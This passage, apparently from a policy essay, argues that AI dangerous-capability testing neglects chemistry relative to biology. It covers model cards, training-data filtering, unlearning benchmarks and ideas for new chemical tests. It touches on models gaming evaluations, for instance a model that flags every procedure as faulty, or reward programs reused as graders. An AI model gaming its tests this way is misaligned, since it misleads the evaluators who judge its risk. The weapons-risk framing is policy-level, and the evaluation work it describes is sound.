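OpenAI's model card states that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in "Biological and Chemical" risk, but the five sets of tests under that heading are all biological. Outside experts also assessed the model and may have considered chemistry. However, Wallace and colleagues describe a "High" model as one that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and their description does not mention chemistry.

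The study also left out gpt-oss-20b, the one that counts as small, because the larger model is more capable. This is sensible for biology and cybersecurity, where a reassuring result for the larger model probably holds for the smaller one, but there is no chemistry result for the larger model.

Research on safeguards has concentrated on biology too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues write that the method could work in other fields, but they applied it only to biology.

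Their filter depended on earlier work in biology. It started from a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents. The strictest version removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The WMDP project had collected the 24,453 documents for experiments in "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues aimed their main unlearning experiments at biology and cybersecurity, although their benchmark also covers chemistry.

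A chemical version of the filter would need its own collection of documents and might be harder to build. Toxic chemistry shares much of its vocabulary with pesticides, medicines and industrial safety, so filtering by a list of terms could remove a lot of useful text. Removing only some of the relevant text may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability.

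Public policy has also singled out biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order set no such threshold for models trained on chemical reactions. Meta's policy includes chemical weapons in its medium-impact outcome but names only biological weapons in its high-impact one.

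This section describes only published work. Companies and governments may run chemical tests without publishing the results, as AISI does with its private chemistry questions. The gap in testing between chemistry and the other two fields could therefore be smaller than it appears, but outsiders deciding whether to trust a downloaded model have only the published results.

### Chemicals do not reproduce

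The best argument for putting biology first is that its worst case is far worse. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for the company's focus on biology. A virus could spread far beyond the people an attacker first exposes, and some practical barriers have weakened because DNA synthesis is cheaper and standard kits and equipment are easier to buy. Anthropic's stricter safeguards also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company made biological weapons a major initial focus because of the consequences it thought they could have.

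The arithmetic of spread supports this ranking. A chemical release can harm people only with the amount that someone made and released, so an attacker who wants many more victims generally needs more material or a more effective release. An infection makes its own material. If each infected person infects R others, the number of cases after n rounds is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ

If each infected person infects two others (R = 2), one case becomes a total of 65,535 after 15 rounds of transmission. Immunity, quarantine and treatment would slow a real outbreak, but a chemical can't multiply in any comparable way.

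The argument that biology needs more testing because its agents can spread applies only to agents that pass between people. Many biological agents and all toxins do not, so by the same reasoning they should rank closer to chemical weapons than to a pandemic virus. A developer that gives this reason for its priorities would need to show that its biology tests concentrate on transmissible agents.

Which test to add next depends on how many tests each field already has, as well as on which risk is greater. Tests in the same field overlap, so each new one usually adds less than the one before. Suppose each further test in a field is worth half as much as the previous one. An eleventh biology test is then worth more than a second chemistry test only if biological risk matters more than 512 times as much as chemical risk (2⁹). If each further test keeps 80% of the previous one's value, the required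 ratio falls to about 7.5 (1/0.8⁹).

Nobody has measured how quickly the value of tests declines, and the ratio of biological to chemical risk is just as uncertain. A pandemic could kill thousands of times as many people as any chemical attack by a non-state group has killed. But chemical attacks are more common, and in the POICN database, about nine times as many chemical plots as biological ones led to the use of an agent. After accounting for likelihood, the ratio of expected harm is probably smaller than the ratio between the worst cases, though it could still be large.

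The ranking may also be different for small models. A weak model fails first at the hardest tasks, so any real help it gives is more likely to be with a comparatively simple attack, such as some chemical attacks, than with engineering a pandemic. But people who attempt these simpler chemical attacks already succeed fairly often without a model, which leaves less for the model to add.

The scale of harm justifies more testing in biology than in chemistry, perhaps much more. But it is a weak reason to have no test of chemical planning at all, because public tests of synthesis planning already exist and developers could easily use them. Scale also doesn't explain why cybersecurity gets so much attention, since most cyberattacks kill nobody, but cyberattacks are common and the tests are easy to run.

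### When biology stands in for chemistry

Developers and governments often put chemical and biological weapons in one category, as OpenAI and NIST's draft guidance do. This grouping makes sense because toxins and drugs fall between the two fields, both kinds of laboratory work depend on tacit knowledge, and much of the testing infrastructure can serve both. It becomes a problem when people use a biology result to settle a question about chemistry.

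For general models, biology scores are a reasonable guide to chemical knowledge. Across eleven of the model set-ups that Shanghai AI Lab tested, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Chem scores is about 0.85. All eleven also scored higher in biology, so they would probably reach a warning threshold there first. Relying on biology tests is therefore cautious for a hosted model, because the safeguards they trigger can cover both fields. When Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 might help people with a basic scientific background make weapons, it activated protections against chemical as well as biological misuse.

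That reasoning fails for a model with specialised training. Solvent, with 8 billion parameters, plans syntheses about as well as much larger commercial models, and a virology test would not reveal that ability. If a company discovered the mistake after releasing an open model, it could not withdraw the weights.

In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne argues that a proxy stops working when the two things it combines diverge, and that an alarm based on biology could miss a rise in chemical capability. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that a pandemic virus is a poor proxy for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread, because each involves different technical steps. They add that some AI companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but give no such detail for chemical or explosive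 attacks.

osint4cbrne also attributes the criticism to the OPCW, and calls the 2026 report of its working group on AI the first treaty-level acknowledgement that bundling has a cost. The OPCW report contains no such acknowledgement. No passage in it criticises AI developers for letting biology stand in for chemistry. The commentary that osint4cbrne cites for the bluntest version of the claim dates from November 2025, about four months before the OPCW published the report.

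Researchers have proposed "red-flag" tests to detect biological design tools that could significantly help with serious misuse. The working group suggests that sellers of synthesis-planning software might use similar tests. It also says that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry.

OpenAI's model card and Meta's assessment are enough to support the criticism of bundling, without the OPCW's authority. They show that developers have reached conclusions about a combined category with little or no chemical evidence. This has probably not hidden much danger in ordinary general models, but a biology score cannot be used to judge the danger of a small model trained on chemical reactions.

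### Who writes the tests and how they mark them

Biology has organisations that specialise in writing tests for AI models. Besides SecureBio's four tests, Wallace and colleagues used material developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Anthropic also uses SecureBio's virology test, and has run several trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with or without Claude. Its laboratory pilot with eight people found no benefit from the model, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. In 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

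None of these projects has a published chemical counterpart. A company preparing a release will tend to use the tests it can get, and researchers build on data that others have already collected, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The imbalance can therefore sustain itself, because having few chemical tests leaves little evidence about chemical risk, which makes it hard to persuade anyone to pay for more tests. A shortage of test-writers may explain much of the gap, but it cannot justify it, because the shortage is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

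Chemists with the right expertise already work for the treaty system, but few of them seem to write tests for language models. The OPCW works with a network of designated laboratories, and its working group wants them to help check AI tools that identify chemicals from instrument readings.

Cybersecurity has a different advantage, which is that testers can give a model practical tasks. In a "capture the flag" problem, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a program marks the attempt by checking whether the text matches. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on the easier problems and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. A tester can also let the model carry out a whole attack on an isolated network, which is much closer to the real task than a written question.

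Software can grade answers about a molecule's structure exactly and check a proposed synthesis roughly, but it can't tell whether a purification would work in the laboratory. This helps explain why cybersecurity has more tests than chemistry, but not why biology does, because biological laboratory work is no easier for software to check.

The danger of writing chemical tests is also a weak explanation for why chemistry is tested less than biology. Realistic questions about making a weapon could help someone make one, so WMDP left out the most sensitive material. But biology questions carry the same danger, and WMDP still checked its public biology questions against a sensitive set.

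Chemistry questions may be somewhat harder to write safely than biology questions. A biology test can often be organised around named pathogens, whereas the hazard in chemistry depends on the starting materials, conditions, quantity and intended use as well as the substance. Changing one detail can turn an ordinary industrial question into a sensitive one. This is a good reason to keep some tests secret or use harmless substitutes, but not to go without tests.

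Companies also know little about what real attackers lack. Hersman and Nelson suspect that some AI laboratories have retreated from safety commitments partly because they don't have the classified information needed to fulfil them, and propose joint teams of government and company staff with security clearances. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more about potential attackers' plans and intentions.

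The last explanation is a lack of past cases, but this should discourage testing in biology more than in chemistry, because POICN contains far fewer biological plots than chemical ones. The Future of Life Institute (2024) calls the small chemical attacks of the past fifty years "isolated cases", and without a good record of attacks it is hard to check whether any test predicts real danger. Large chemical attacks are rare, but that is part of the earlier argument about scale.

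### What a better chemical test would measure

More questions about named poisons would mostly repeat WMDP-Chem. A better test would measure whether a model can plan a synthesis, explain why a reaction failed, or predict what will change in a larger batch. The test could use harmless molecules.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet and trained their model to find them. Chemists could easily copy this method. A tester might change one quantity or delete one step in a standard preparation of aspirin, then ask a model what is wrong. Marking would be almost automatic because the tester already knows the error. A chemist would still have to confirm that the change spoils the result, since many departures from a written procedure do no harm.

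The test would also have to include procedures with nothing wrong. Otherwise a model that reports an error every time would look perfect. Averaging the two success rates fixes this:

score = ½ (share of faulty procedures it flags + share of sound procedures it passes)

A model that flags everything gets 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. To earn credit for understanding, a model should also have to identify the error and give a correction.

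Text-only tests leave out much of what chemists do, such as identifying substances from spectra, judging purity from a chromatogram (a chart of a mixture's separated components), and noticing when a mixture has the wrong colour. A test with images could show a model the infrared spectrum of ethanol and ask what the sample is, or show it two readings from the same reaction and ask whether the reaction has finished. OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept only text, but some small open models also accept images, and a text-only test would not measure how well they interpret them. An image test would measure some tacit knowledge, but not whether anyone could do the work by hand.

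For an open-weight model, the tester should repeat all of this after fine-tuning the model on chemistry. Solvent shows that scores for the released version can be badly misleading. The program that marks the final test should differ from the one that supplied rewards during training. Retraining small models takes little compute, so a developer has little reason to test only the largest model in a family.

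Researchers still need to check whether scores on harmless tests track the dangerous knowledge those tests stand for. A government laboratory could do this for chemistry, as Li and colleagues did for biology, by giving the same models a public and a secret set of questions and publishing only how closely the scores agree. Outsiders could then use the public set with more confidence if the scores agree closely, or know that a low public score is no reassurance if they don't.

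osint4cbrne proposes another kind of test, of whether a model can help investigators detect a chemical weapons programme. The model would receive fragments of public information, such as customs records, satellite images and purchasing documents, some from documented cases and some from innocent businesses. It would have to separate the two. The test would contain no instructions for making anything, so anyone could publish it.

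Such a model's usefulness would depend largely on how often it raised false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 companies have links to a weapons programme, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 90 companies with links and 4,995 without them, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Its overall accuracy would still be about 95%, which is why osint4cbrne recommends that testers report false alarms and calibration separately.

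There is some demand for tests of this kind. The OPCW working group recommends AI tools to spot inconsistencies in states' declarations, and says any AI used in verification must meet strict performance criteria. But osint4cbrne has only low to moderate confidence that a detection benchmark would improve defenders' results. Such a benchmark would also measure a benefit of AI without showing how much a small model could help an attacker.
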